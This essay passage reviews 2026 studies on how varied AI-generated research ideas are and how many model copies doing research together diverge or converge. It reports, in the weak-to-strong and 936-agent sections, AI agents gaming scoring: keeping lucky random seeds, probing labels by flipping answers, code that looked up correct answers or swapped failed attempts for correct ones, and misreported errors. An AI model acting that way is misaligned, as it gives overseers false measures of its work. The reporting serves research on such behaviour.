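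*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) did compare AI ideas with human work, on a much larger scale. Tang and Yang defined 155 research areas, such as pancreatic cancer treatment and offshore wind power, across 12 fields. They gave AI agents the titles and abstracts of five related papers and asked for a new research idea. They used five agent frameworks, meaning software that organises a model's work into steps. In one, the model only had to propose an idea, while in the others agents criticised and revised their ideas, discussed them or entered them in a tournament. Running the frameworks with five models produced 219,655 usable ideas.

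| | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between ideas in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Average distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |

The AI ideas were less spread out than human papers for every framework, every model, and 11 of the 12 fields. In the other, mathematics, they were very slightly more spread out, but the difference was not statistically significant.

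Each combination of model and framework produced one idea from each set of five papers, so the first row of the table mainly compares ideas that started from different papers. Copies given the same five papers would presumably produce more similar ideas.

Starting from five papers could also explain much of the gap. An idea that draws on all five will tend to lie near their midpoint, and midpoints are closer together than the papers themselves. The average similarity between human papers in an area was 0.401. If the five papers in a set are closely related, with a similarity of 0.6 to one another, the squared length of their average is (1 + 4 × 0.6)/5 = 0.68. The midpoints of two sets then have a similarity of 0.401/0.68, or 0.59, and a distance of 0.41, compared with 0.599 for human papers. The ideas of an agent that blended its sources faithfully would therefore look much less diverse than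 human papers, and the real agents came much closer to the human figure.

The comparison in the second row is also uneven. An agent had to start from all five papers, but Tang and Yang counted a later human paper as follow-on work if it cited any one of them, perhaps only for a routine method. Such a paper may draw far more on the dozens of other works it cites. Human researchers rarely start from only five papers, but Tang and Yang chose that number because most of the frameworks could handle only a limited amount of text.

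How far ideas moved from the starting papers depended heavily on the framework. The average distance was 0.265 when the model received a single request and 0.382 with Agent Laboratory, in which two agents play a postdoctoral researcher and a doctoral student. The human average was 0.410. Agent Laboratory's instructions repeatedly tell the agents to make each output very different from the last.

The choice of models is another reason for caution. Four of the five were fairly small open models, with 8 to 35 billion parameters. The fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, was much stronger, but Tang and Yang could afford only 2,400 runs with it, all using starting papers from 2022. Its ideas were the least varied of the five, with an average distance of 0.518, compared with 0.585 for the matching human papers. One model can't establish a trend, but this result doesn't support the hope that only small models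 produce a narrow range of ideas.

The agents proposed new methods much more often than new questions. By an AI model's count, 90.4% of the ideas included a method absent from the starting papers, but only 10.5% addressed a new question. This could matter a lot if a company lets its copies choose their own problems. However, Tang and Yang don't report how often human follow-on papers address a new question, and most of those papers may not do so either.

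### Do reasoning models have more varied ideas?

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, reached a more favourable result for some models. They took 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and used AI to extract each paper's puzzle and its authors' hypotheses. They then gave 26 models the puzzles without the hypotheses. Seven were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The preprints' authors rated the models' hypotheses, providing 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

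Hypotheses from the 19 non-reasoning models clustered tightly. Those from reasoning models were more spread out, and Bao and colleagues found no significant difference in diversity between them and the human authors' hypotheses.

This result is weaker evidence for the diversity of copies than it sounds, because each model gave only one response per paper, so the study never compares two runs of one model on the same puzzle. Bao and colleagues instead measured how similar different models' hypotheses for the same paper were, and how much a single model's hypotheses varied across many papers after subtracting the position of each puzzle. A model would do well on the second measure if it went in a new direction for each new puzzle, even if a thousand copies all went in the same direction on any one puzzle.

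Finding no significant difference also doesn't prove that reasoning models are as diverse as people. Bao and colleagues ran tests that can support a claim of equality, but they report details only for the tests of other findings. They also reduced the embeddings to two or three dimensions before measuring diversity, which discards much of the information. Their result still held with three reduction methods and with a second embedding model.

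### The missing null hypotheses

Bao and colleagues found that every model neglected null hypotheses, which state that there is no effect, relationship or difference. Many studies include a null hypothesis only as a formality, but sometimes it is what the researchers expect to find. For example, Bao and colleagues describe a social media study in which the researchers predicted that changing users' feeds for six months would not alter how they felt about the opposing political party. The models they quote predicted various effects.

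Human authors proposed such a hypothesis in 0.8% of papers, while nearly every model did so in less than 0.4%. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors proposed one, none of the 26 models did. Giving the models more of the paper's introduction made no consistent difference, and even agents that could search the web rarely proposed one.

The models seem to propose a null hypothesis rarely in these cases, rather than never. If each of the 26 models had the same independent chance of proposing one, that chance would be about 0.4%, and it would take roughly 180 attempts to have an even chance of getting one. Copies of a single model might need more, because their attempts would be less independent.

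Some of the gap may come from how the comparison was made. Bao and colleagues took the human hypotheses from finished papers, and some authors write or revise their hypotheses after seeing the results. An author who found no effect has a good reason to predict none, which a model given only the puzzle lacks.

The cause is also unclear. Journals publish relatively few null results, so few appear in models' training data. Preference training might reduce null hypotheses further by teaching models to be agreeable. Bao and colleagues compared three models before and after this training. Two proposed 71% and 91% fewer null hypotheses afterward, but the third proposed 3% more.

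Bao and colleagues then looked for a similar pattern in the abstracts of 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. The share of abstracts without any null statement had been falling, but it rose sharply after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, especially in medicine. They also used embeddings to track the centre of each field. Both centres moved faster after 2022, and medical papers spread out briefly and then drew closer together.

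These trends are weak evidence about AI, because the study doesn't identify which authors used a language model to choose their hypotheses. Other things also changed at the same time, including the amount of research on the pandemic. When Bao and colleagues had an AI model polish 100,000 abstracts from 2019, the proportion of null statements stayed the same, so AI editing alone probably didn't cause the rise.

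### Sorting ideas by kind

Another way to compare ideas is by the kind of contribution they make. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, did this for 11,683 papers from machine-learning conferences and *Nature Communications*. For each paper, they identified four to eight earlier works that probably inspired it, and gave those works' titles and abstracts to nine models to generate ideas from. An AI model then sorted the human and AI ideas into seven kinds of research gap, such as a missing explanation or a risk of failure, and seven kinds of method.

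The models' ideas focused on connecting existing work much more often than human ideas did. Between 47% and 64% of each model's ideas started from the claim that some literatures or methods were disconnected, compared with 12.1% of human ideas. Between 22.5% and 38.7% proposed combining or unifying existing approaches, compared with 5.1% of human ideas. In a closer look at two of the models, "integrate" was the main verb in 34% of their ideas and 2% of human ones. People were about ten times as likely to propose replacing something.

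Chen and colleagues measured variety with normalized entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ / ln 7,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of ideas in the *i*th kind. *H* is 1 if all seven kinds are equally common and 0 if every idea is of one kind. For research gaps, humans scored 0.93 and the models between 0.55 and 0.76. Raising 7 to the power *H* turns this into an effective number of kinds, which is 6.1 for humans and between 2.9 and 4.4 for the models.

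Each model proposed only one idea per paper, but the result still limits how much copies of a model would vary in the kind of idea they propose for the same problem. The entropy for a single problem can't, on average, exceed the entropy for ideas pooled across problems, because pooling also includes differences between problems. For example, if a model always proposed a connection in biology and always proposed a missing explanation in physics, its pooled ideas would include two kinds, but its copies would all propose the same kind on any one problem.

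The task may have favoured connections, because the models were told to look for gaps across a handful of papers and the researchers who wrote the real papers were not. But Chen and colleagues found the same preference when they reworded the instructions, and when they gave two models summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to a population of copies. Groups of agents, each group running a single model, searched papers published up to the end of 2025 in one of four areas of AI research. The agents wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with papers that humans published in 2026. A language model checked whether each proposal and paper had the same type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach or research plan, and rare matches counted for more.

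The agents' proposals matched the human papers only 18% as well as the human papers matched one another. The agents were much better at identifying the problems that people went on to study than the specific approaches people used. Making the agent populations up to 17 times larger helped little, and the scores levelled off well below the human level. This is a reason not to assume that more copies will eventually cover what a field of people would try.

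A proposal that matches no human paper might be a good idea that everyone missed, so human papers are an imperfect standard. Zhong and colleagues tested this possibility by asking experts to review proposals and papers without knowing which were which. Proposals that matched no human paper received the worst ratings, which suggests that most were weaker ideas rather than overlooked opportunities. But the experts were judging unfinished plans, and an unusual idea may look weak until someone has tried it.

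The diversity of ideas within the populations depended heavily on the model and the set-up. In the field of machine-learning systems, human papers scored 85% for diversity. Agents running Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 17% when they knew only their field, and 53% when they had assigned topics and could see earlier proposals. With the same help, agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 81%. Their proposals were more diverse than those of Llama 4 Scout but matched human ideas less often.

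### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from which ideas each study compares.

| Study | Ideas compared | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Bisht and colleagues | Repeated runs of one model, and runs of different models, on one paper | None |
| Tang and Yang | Ideas from different starting papers in one research area | Papers in the same area and later papers citing them |
| Bao and colleagues | Different models on one puzzle, and one model across many puzzles | The authors' own hypotheses |
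| Chen and colleagues | One model's kinds of idea across thousands of papers | The idea in each real paper |
| Zhong and colleagues | Many agents running one model in one field | Papers published the following year |

No study in the table gives many copies and many scientists the same question and counts the approaches each group takes. That experiment would be expensive, but it would test the objection to copies much more directly.

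The two studies that examined reasoning had different results. Bao and colleagues found that reasoning models had more varied ideas. Chen and colleagues switched reasoning on in two models and found that it made their ideas less varied. In the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, the share of ideas based on a missing connection rose from 50% to 71%. Chen and colleagues ran the cleaner test, because Bao and colleagues compared reasoning models with entirely different models, some of them very small. But the cleaner test covers only two models. Both results could be right, because ideas can be far apart in embedding distance and still be of the same kind. For example, a hypothesis linking a protein to sleep and one linking soil bacteria to drought both propose a connection.

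Embedding distance is useful because software can compute it for hundreds of thousands of ideas and it can reveal when many of them cover the same subjects. It is less suited to telling approaches apart. "The drug reduces inflammation" and "the drug does not reduce inflammation" will usually be close together, although they are opposite predictions. A physicist's and an economist's descriptions of the same method may be far apart.

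The average distance between ideas also doesn't show how many approaches there are. Suppose a thousand ideas consist of 500 copies of one idea and 500 copies of another, and the distance between the two is 1. The average distance is then about 0.5. A thousand different ideas, each at a distance of 0.5 from all the others, have about the same average, even though they contain a thousand approaches instead of two. Tang and Yang found that AI ideas were 7.5% less spread out than human papers, but the agents' shortfall in the number of approaches could be much larger or much smaller than 7.5%.

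Averages are also insensitive to rare ideas, which matter most in a search. If one idea in a hundred went from a typical distance of 0.55 from the others to 1, the average distance between ideas would rise by only about 0.01.

Sorting ideas by kind avoids some of these problems, but seven categories are very coarse. Two proposals to replace part of a training method count as the same kind even if they replace different parts for different reasons. Zhong and colleagues compare problems, approaches and plans, which comes closer to counting distinct approaches, but they rely on a language model to decide what matches.

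### Choosing among the ideas

A laboratory that can't test every proposal must also choose among them, and varied ideas are of little use if the judge always picks the same sort. Bao and colleagues found that AI judges rated nearly every hypothesis as fairly good, while scientists gave weak ones very low scores. The correlation between an AI judge's ratings and the scientists' never exceeded 0.35. The AI judges also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. On a scale from 1 to 9, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the AI hypotheses an average of 6.7 and the human ones 4.4. The scientists rated only AI hypotheses, so the study can't show how they would have compared the two.

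Training can make AI judges agree with scientists more often. Bao and colleagues trained a model on the scientists' ratings. Given two biology hypotheses, the model picked the one that the scientist considered more novel 69% of the time. But the scientists were most willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own work, and how likely a hypothesis seemed to be true affected their willingness about two and a half times as much as its novelty did. Copies trained on such ratings could learn the same caution.

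## What happened when many copies did research together?

Unlike a model that only writes a proposal, copies that carry out research see experimental results as they work. Those results could make their research more diverse, if each copy follows up a different surprise, or less diverse, if they all switch to whatever is working best. Several experiments in 2025 and 2026 had AI agents do research and recorded whether their approaches diverged or converged.

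### Nine copies and one problem

The closest test comes from Anthropic. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on the open problem of how to train a strong AI model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. People will face a similar problem if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

Both models in the experiment were small, with about 4 billion parameters for the strong one and 0.5 billion for the weak one. Their main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The weak model labelled the training examples, making many mistakes, and the copies looked for ways to train the strong model on those labels without passing on the mistakes. Their score was the performance gap recovered,

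PGR = (*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*),

where *W* is the weak teacher's accuracy, *C* is the accuracy of the strong model when it learns from correct labels, and *S* is its accuracy when it learns by the new method. Suppose *W* is 60% and *C* is 80%. A method that reaches 70% then scores 0.5.

Wen and colleagues compared two teams of nine copies. Each copy in one team started with a different, loosely described research direction, while the other team had no assigned directions. Every copy had its own workspace and could run any experiments it chose, read the others' findings on a shared forum and borrow their code.

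To track variety, Claude sorted each idea into one of eleven families of methods, such as distillation, data filtering and self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Wen and colleagues then calculated the entropy of the team's ideas at each step. Chen and colleagues used the same measure for kinds of research idea, but here it is unscaled and uses base-2 logarithms, so the result is in bits. If each of the nine copies works on a different family, the entropy is 3.17 bits. If six work on self-training and three on distillation, it is 0.92 bits, equivalent to about 1.9 equally popular families.

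The copies without assigned directions soon converged on a few families of methods, especially self-training. Those with different starting points kept exploring a wider range of methods, improved faster and finished with a higher score. Their best method reached a PGR of 0.97 after five days and 800 combined hours of work. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per hour of a copy's time. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23.

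This supports both sides of the argument about copies. Left alone, the copies did what critics predict, but a short instruction to each one was enough to prevent it. It also partly addresses the doubt about whether copies assigned to unusual methods by a coordinator would drift back to their favourites, since these nine, as a team, did not.

However, the experiment had only one team in each condition, so luck could explain some of the difference. It also can't show why the undirected copies converged. They had the same weights, but they could also read one another's results on a forum, and people who share a forum might converge too. Repeating the experiment without the forum, or with nine human researchers, would help separate these explanations.

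The entropy measure is also incomplete because it describes the team at only one moment. If all nine copies tried self-training on Monday, distillation on Tuesday and data filtering on Wednesday, the entropy would be zero each day, even though the team had covered three families by the end.

The scores of 0.97 and 0.23 overstate the copies' advantage over people. Two people working eight hours a day for a week would have worked 112 hours, about a seventh of the copies' total. They were also tuning other people's methods, whereas the copies were free to invent their own. The copies could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which let them learn about the test. Some tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. Some worked out the correct label for an uncertain example by changing one answer and checking whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues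 hadn't predicted any of these tricks.

The copies' methods also had mixed success elsewhere. Wen and colleagues tried two of them on mathematics and programming tasks. The best method worked on both, and the other worked only on mathematics. They also tried one of the copies' best methods, which had scored 0.78, with the systems Anthropic uses to train its commercial models. It improved Claude Sonnet 4 by 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from noise. They suspect they had not adapted the method well, since they tried only one way of asking the model which reply it preferred. But they also say the copies' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they were developed on. Using varied methods doesn't prevent this if all nine copies are trying to raise the same score on the same data.

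Some less formal trials bear on whether a copy can coordinate the others. Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas in advance for the copies to carry out. The pool was again heavily skewed towards self-training, and further rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced the skew but didn't remove it. The copies also made much less progress than when they received loose directions and worked out the details themselves. So a model's own list of ideas may be as narrow as the choices its copies make without direction.

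### Reducing variety on purpose

The directed team may have done better because it was more varied, or because some of the assigned directions happened to be good. In *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) studied variety more systematically. They used MLE-bench, a set of 75 tasks from past competitions on the website Kaggle, in which an agent has to build the most accurate machine-learning model it can for a given dataset. An agent wins a medal if its score would have placed it high enough among the human entrants.

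They first examined 11,000 attempts by agents running six language models. Each agent began by drafting up to five solutions, and they measured diversity as the entropy of the types of machine-learning model the agent planned to use. Agents with more varied drafts tended to win more medals. The three stronger language models used 3.5 types on average in their first five drafts, and the three weaker ones used 2.8. By itself, this correlation is poor evidence that variety helps, because a more capable model could easily have both more ideas and better programming skills.

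The software around the model also affected how varied its work was. When OpenAI's o3 ran in one agent framework, two types of model accounted for 70% of its first drafts. In another framework, four types accounted for 68%. The weights were the same in both cases, so a model's behaviour in one framework can be a bad guide to how varied its copies could be.

Audran-Reiss and colleagues then reduced variety deliberately. They took two agent frameworks, both running DeepSeek R1, and gave each agent ten attempts at 22 of the tasks. They compared the normal instructions, which asked for different ideas each time, with altered ones that asked for similar ideas. Under the altered instructions, the share of tasks on which an agent's first five drafts used no more than two types of model rose from 40% to 70%. The share of attempts that won a medal fell by 6.9 percentage points in one framework and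 8.4 in the other.

About half of this fall came from two tasks, in which agents had to convert written English and Russian into the words a person would say aloud. The agents with less variety kept trying to use a language model called T5, failed to get it working and ran out of time. The normal agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other ideas to try. Without these two tasks, the fall would have been roughly 3 to 4 points.

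Variety therefore helped partly because an agent that failed to program one idea could still succeed with a different one. That benefit should shrink as models become better programmers, and DeepSeek R1 was far behind the best models of late 2026. Audran-Reiss and colleagues expect variety to matter more for finding good ideas as programming improves, but their experiment didn't test this.

The altered instructions also dropped the usual request for one simple draft, two moderately complex ones and two advanced ones. Some of the lost medals may have come from losing that sensible progression. Because the experiment only made agents less varied than usual, it can't show how much they would gain from being more varied than usual. Still, together with the nine-copy experiment, it suggests that a company could lose performance by letting its copies converge, and that it can affect how varied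 they are just by changing their instructions.

### A community of 936 agents

In both experiments, researchers chose the goal and the measure of success in advance. A much larger project gave agents more freedom. For *A Society of AI Scientists* (November 2026), Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues let 936 agents, run by 35 human laboratories, work alongside one another for twelve weeks. The agents wrote 936 studies on subjects from machine learning to the physics of the Sun (בליזובסקי, 2026, *936 סוכני בינה מלאכותית ניהלו קהילה מדעית משלהם במשך שלושה חודשים*).

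*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes the results in detail. The human operators provided the hardware, budgets and research topics, but they were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. The agents shared a server for their papers and exchanged around 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they had set up themselves.

Two of Google's Gemini models compared 202 of the agents' studies with similar human preprints from the same months, without being told who wrote each one. The table shows the average difference on a ten-point scale.

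| Quality | Agents' score minus humans' score |
|---|---|
| Claims that match the evidence | +2.08 |
| Rigour of experiments | +2.01 |
| Detail needed to repeat the work | +1.27 |
| Significance | −0.30 |
| Novelty | −0.39 |

The agents' advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Studies from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly overall from the human preprints. The gap in novelty was small, but human judges might have seen a wider one, since Bao and colleagues found that AI judges rated AI hypotheses as more novel than human ones.

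A second comparison found a far larger difference. The agents' most popular subject was continual learning, or how a model can learn new things without losing old skills. Ahmad and colleagues compared the agents' 125 main studies on this subject with 166 human papers that leading conferences had accepted in 2025 and 2026. Of the human papers, 90% introduced something new, such as a method, a phenomenon or a benchmark, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. A solution that beat the strongest existing one appeared in 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agents' studies. Most agents stopped after diagnosing a problem in a test they had built themselves.

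Part of this gap comes from selection, because conferences choose papers largely for their novelty, while the archive of agents' studies also included those with nothing new. Suppose that half of all human submissions introduce something new, and that reviewers accept 45% of those and 5% of the rest. The conference would then accept a quarter of its submissions, and 90% of the accepted papers would introduce something new. With these invented but plausible rates, a fair comparison would be 50% of human submissions against 20% of the agents' studies, still a substantial gap.

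The agents' circumstances may explain some of the rest. They mostly ran experiments on models with no more than 14 billion parameters, so that other agents could check every result by running the code. Those experiments would miss anything that appears only in larger models. The community also gave as much credit for negative results as for positive ones, which encourages honesty but gives an agent less reason to keep going until it has a solution. Only 22.6% of the studies reported that their main hypothesis was supported. Because people assigned the topics, the study can't show what the agents would have chosen to work on.

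Low novelty also doesn't necessarily mean low variety, since a thousand researchers could each make a small, unoriginal contribution to a different question. The agents may have been less inventive than the people who publish at leading conferences, in which case a thousand different models of the same ability would have done no better. The evidence about variety comes from how the agents checked and copied one another.

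### Shared blind spots and visible scores

Many of the agents ran on the same families of models, and Maier reports that they shared blind spots as a result. For example, in 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, the agents treated this as proof that no effect existed. Human scientists often make this mistake too, but an agent reviewing another agent's paper is unlikely to object to reasoning it would use itself.

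One laboratory founded a journal in the final week, and its agents handled 1,408 reviews for less than $53. Reviewers who read only the text of a paper found the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts. But they made the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, even though those versions openly discussed the limitation. More reviews of this kind would have added little, which is consistent with the formula for correlated judges.

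Running the code was much more informative. While the reviewers were offline, the agent editing the journal read the code behind three submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One program looked up the correct answers, and another replaced failed attempts with correct ones. In a separate exercise, an agent turned 276 of the reviewers' criticisms into tests and ran them on the original data. The tests overturned the paper's main conclusion for 77 of the 156 criticisms that reviewers had called major and 24 of the 120 they had called minor.

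A copy can therefore catch another copy's mistakes if it can check them against something besides its own judgement, such as a program's output. Such checks help less with deciding what a result means. At one point, agents hit limits on how often they could use a model, plotted the thousands of resulting errors, and presented them as a "collapse" in self-improvement. The numbers were accurate, so recomputing them would not have revealed the problem.

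In controlled trials within the same project, agents that could see each other's scores converged on an early leader instead of exploring. Zollman's simulations predict this for any community, human or not, whose members see every result at once. The same may have happened to Anthropic's undirected copies, which shared their findings. If so, separating the copies for a while could have preserved some variety.

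But the agents in the larger community also made little cumulative progress. Chains of citations, in which one study builds on another that builds on a third, were no longer than chance would produce. Hiding results would make it even harder for agents to build on one another's work, so a company would have to decide when to share them.

### Ten thousand agents and a fluid

The 936 agents produced few new ideas, yet in the same months AI systems solved some of the hardest problems in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is to determine whether they can break down for a fluid that starts out moving smoothly. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that they can, along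 with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

This was a case of many copies working together. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that up to 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, which is at most about a hundred years of agents' time. Different groups followed different lines of reasoning, and OpenAI's researchers judged which ideas were useful enough to carry from one group to another. The company had arranged the agents much as the theory of transient diversity recommends, in partly separate groups that shared only some of their findings.

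How much of the idea came from the agents is disputed. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) summarises a complaint by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on the problem for almost a year with the help of Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI started its own effort on 1 September, after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, and its approach was similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's.

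OpenAI says that its researchers and agents did not see the pair's work. But according to *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026), OpenAI's first account did not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of Codex had helped improve its models. There is no evidence that this gave the agents the idea. Still, the case is weaker evidence of independent discovery than if the two projects had had no contact.

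### Results that specialists did not expect

Critics worry that models trained on human writing will repeat whatever human experts believe. Several results from 2026 are evidence against a strong version of this worry. The standard way to compute a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies, takes about *n* log *n* steps for *n* numbers. Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* that in October, OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that need slightly fewer steps, both for Fourier transforms and for multiplying large whole numbers. The mathematician David Harvey noted that specialists had widely believed *n* log *n* was the best possible for multiplication.

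In November, OpenAI proved that in the standard model of such computations, the Fourier transform takes about *n* times the square root of log *n* operations and no fewer. For a million numbers, log *n* is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so ignoring constant factors, this lowers the count from 20 million operations to 4.5 million.

Later in October, OpenAI's models also disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to Moon's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (2026). The hypothesis concerns puzzles that ask whether a set of simple logical conditions can all be true at once. It holds that the number of steps needed to solve the hardest of these puzzles grows exponentially with the number of variables. Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026) calls it a foundational assumption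 of computer science, and many other results depend on it.

Another result concerns multiplying two *n* × *n* tables of numbers, which takes about *n*^ω steps for some exponent ω. Many specialists had guessed that ω was 2. Torres (2026), in *No. 036* of the newsletter The Hallway Track, describes an OpenAI paper that puts ω at exactly 9/4, with a Lean proof covering methods that don't use division.

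The disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, often mentioned alongside these results, did not overturn a consensus. The conjecture says that on any shape with flat sides, in any number of dimensions, the number of edges needed to walk between two corners is at most some fixed power of the number of sides and dimensions. OpenAI's model disproved it in November. Huiberts writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that some researchers had expected the conjecture to be true and others false, while most would not have bet either way.

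OpenAI's solutions to two mathematical problems offer some evidence on how copies compare with a varied group of people. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls leading Polymath projects on both problems, in which mathematicians worked together in public online. The first, in 2010, tried to settle the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The second, in 2015 and 2016, tried to prove the sunflower conjecture. A large enough collection of sets must contain several that all overlap in exactly the same elements, and the conjecture is that the number of sets needed grows only exponentially with the size of the sets. Both projects failed, and OpenAI released solutions to both problems on the same day in November 2026. The comparison isn't equal, because the model had another decade of published mathematics to draw on, but the variety of an open human collaboration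 had not been enough to solve either problem.

People can also miss a fairly simple solution. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open for about fifty years. The mathematician Noga Alon found it surprising that the proof was short (Howlett 2026, *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*). Mathematicians had studied the problem extensively, but apparently they had all overlooked this approach or given up on it too soon.

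These successes show that AI models don't have exactly the same blind spots as people, but not that copies of one model are varied. Suppose human mathematicians have tried 50 of the 100 possible approaches to a problem, and copies of a model would only ever try ten. If one of those ten is new to people and works, the copies will solve the problem despite trying far fewer approaches.

Having many copies also makes it easier to go against expert opinion. Among 10,000 copies, a few will probably try to beat a limit that nearly all of them believe in, and Lean will accept a correct proof even if the other copies think it's unlikely.

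### Who chose the problems?

It is hard to say how much help the models had. The prompt for the cycle double cover proof included an instruction not to give up, which is less help than a supervisor would usually give a student. By contrast, Alpöge guided Claude through much of the work on its November proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, and has said that Claude moved far ahead of him only near the end. *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI has not disclosed the computing time, the prompt or the amount of human steering for the Hirsch disproof. These details matter for judging the model's independence, because a person who tells a model to look for a counterexample has already made one of the most important decisions.

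In every one of these cases, people had also posed the question. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the Millennium problems in 2000, and Kalai chose the subjects of the two Polymath projects. OpenAI pointed its agents at all the open Millennium problems and a few others because of rumours about what other people had achieved, and the agents didn't decide to put 10,000 workers on Navier–Stokes.

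Mathematicians spent centuries building up this stock of questions, and a famous conjecture is valuable mostly because someone saw that it was worth asking. A model can use these questions even if it can't add new ones. In *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment*, Wesley (2026) studied mixed teams of models that chose some of their own directions and found new results on five problems. But these agents, too, were pursuing a goal that people had set.

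Companies also publicise their successes more than their failures. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the six Millennium problems then open, and it would be useful to know what the agents tried on the other five. If the groups working on a problem all failed in the same way, that would be a sign of the narrowness that critics describe, while many different kinds of failure would suggest that the problem was too hard.

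Another difficulty is that new questions often come from understanding old answers. Nobody yet understands the computer-checked proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, and Torres describes a project in which mathematicians are trying to extract a readable argument from it. Until they or the models understand the proof, it settles the hypothesis but leads to few new questions.

Like these mathematical problems, much AI research is well specified. A laboratory can ask its copies to reach the same test score with half the computing power, and a computer can check whether they succeeded. On such tasks, the results of 2026 make it hard to argue that copies are too similar to make major discoveries. But whoever picks the test has to judge whether a better score will lead to a better model. Anthropic's nine copies recovered 97% of the gap on the measure they were given, but one of their best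 methods then made no detectable difference to a commercial model. Wen and colleagues expect that designing good measures will become the main bottleneck in alignment research. If copies of one model take over that job too, a shared mistake about what is worth measuring could misdirect all their work, however varied their methods are.

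## Can variety be added to copies on purpose?

Anthropic's nine copies stayed varied when each began with a different research direction, but people had to supply the directions. Other methods need less outside help. Some only change a setting or a line in the instructions, while others require retraining the model or paying for several models.

### More randomness and longer lists

The easiest method is to raise the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each fragment of text. If a fragment's normal probability is *p*, a temperature of *T* makes it proportional to *p*^(1/*T*). Suppose one fragment normally has a 90% chance and ten others have 1% each. At *T* = 2, the first falls to 49% and the others rise to about 5% each.

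But temperature affects every fragment, not only the few that determine the approach. If the chance of an unsuitable fragment at each step rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, the chance that a proposal of 500 fragments contains none falls from 61% to 8%. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) describes a method that limits the damage by raising the temperature only for planning. The model brainstorms a short plan at a temperature of 1.2, then writes the full answer at the normal setting.

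Small increases in temperature mostly don't change which words a model uses most often. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) gave six models from three families a word-association test of creativity at temperatures of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2. On average, a model's ten most common words made up 25.5% of its output, and "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the most common words in all three families. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) also finds that rules for sampling text often fail to recover meaningful diversity.

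In verbalized sampling, another method that takes little compute, the user asks a model for several answers at once, each with its probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of requesting five jokes about coffee and then drawing one at random according to the probabilities the model stated. The model can avoid some repetition because it has access to the earlier answers in its list, while separate copies don't have access to each other's answers.

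Asking for probabilities may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with simply asking for many answers, on questions with many valid answers. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the valid ones when simply asked, and 87.2% when it also had to state probabilities. A small Llama model did slightly better when it stated probabilities, rising from 92.4% to 93.8%. Research problems have no known set of valid answers, and a long list of ideas can still be narrow, like the pool of research ideas Claude wrote for Anthropic's copies.

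### Telling copies to differ

A coordinator can also ask each copy to be different. In *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write short stories, slogans and unusual uses for everyday objects, with 150 answers per prompt. Some instructions asked the model to make its answer stand out from others that might be written for the same task, without showing it any. These instructions raised the average embedding distance between answers by 0.04 to 0.06 and used only about 1.1 times as much text. Automatic quality scores also rose.

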